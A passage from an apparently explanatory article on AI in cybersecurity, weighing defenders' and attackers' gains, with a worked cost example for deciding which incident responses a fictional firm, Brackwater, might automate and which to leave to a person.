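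Defenders also have advantages in using AI. They can search their own systems with full access and documentation, and one repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, whereas an attacker has to break into each company separately. Models already help analysts take malware apart. In October, researchers used AI to find the hidden flaws in PHP, and the fix gave users a chance to act before most attackers knew where to look. The response was disruptive, however, since European governments took websites offline on the day the fix appeared.

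There are good counterarguments to most of this. Noisy attacks help defenders only if someone is monitoring the network, and nobody at Brackwater does so at night. Martin also quotes the NCSC's warning that future frameworks may be quieter. The advice on good practice is decades old, and many organisations that have ignored it lack the staff to catch up quickly. Weaknesses that experts know well can still exist in thousands of companies, and a cheap, exhaustive search exploits this.

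Chismon recommends that defenders start automating with low-risk work, such as having a model summarise reports about threats. He would judge other uses by how far an action reaches, how much it could disrupt, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can undo it. As a rough example, suppose one alarm in 50 is real, and acting on it prevents $100,000 of damage. Disconnecting a laptop costs $100 in lost work, so responding to all 50 alarms costs $5,000 and is worthwhile. Stopping a production line costs $20,000, so the same policy would cost $1 million. Brackwater could let software disconnect laptops by itself but should have a person decide whether to stop the production line.

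On the present evidence, attackers have gained more in the short term, mainly against organisations that can't install fixes or respond to an alarm within hours. Large companies with their own security teams may be little worse off, and some may be better off. A shortage of outside help widens this gap. When Sygnia ran out of staff in October, it turned away new clients, so a small company that waits until after a break-in to look for investigators may not find any.
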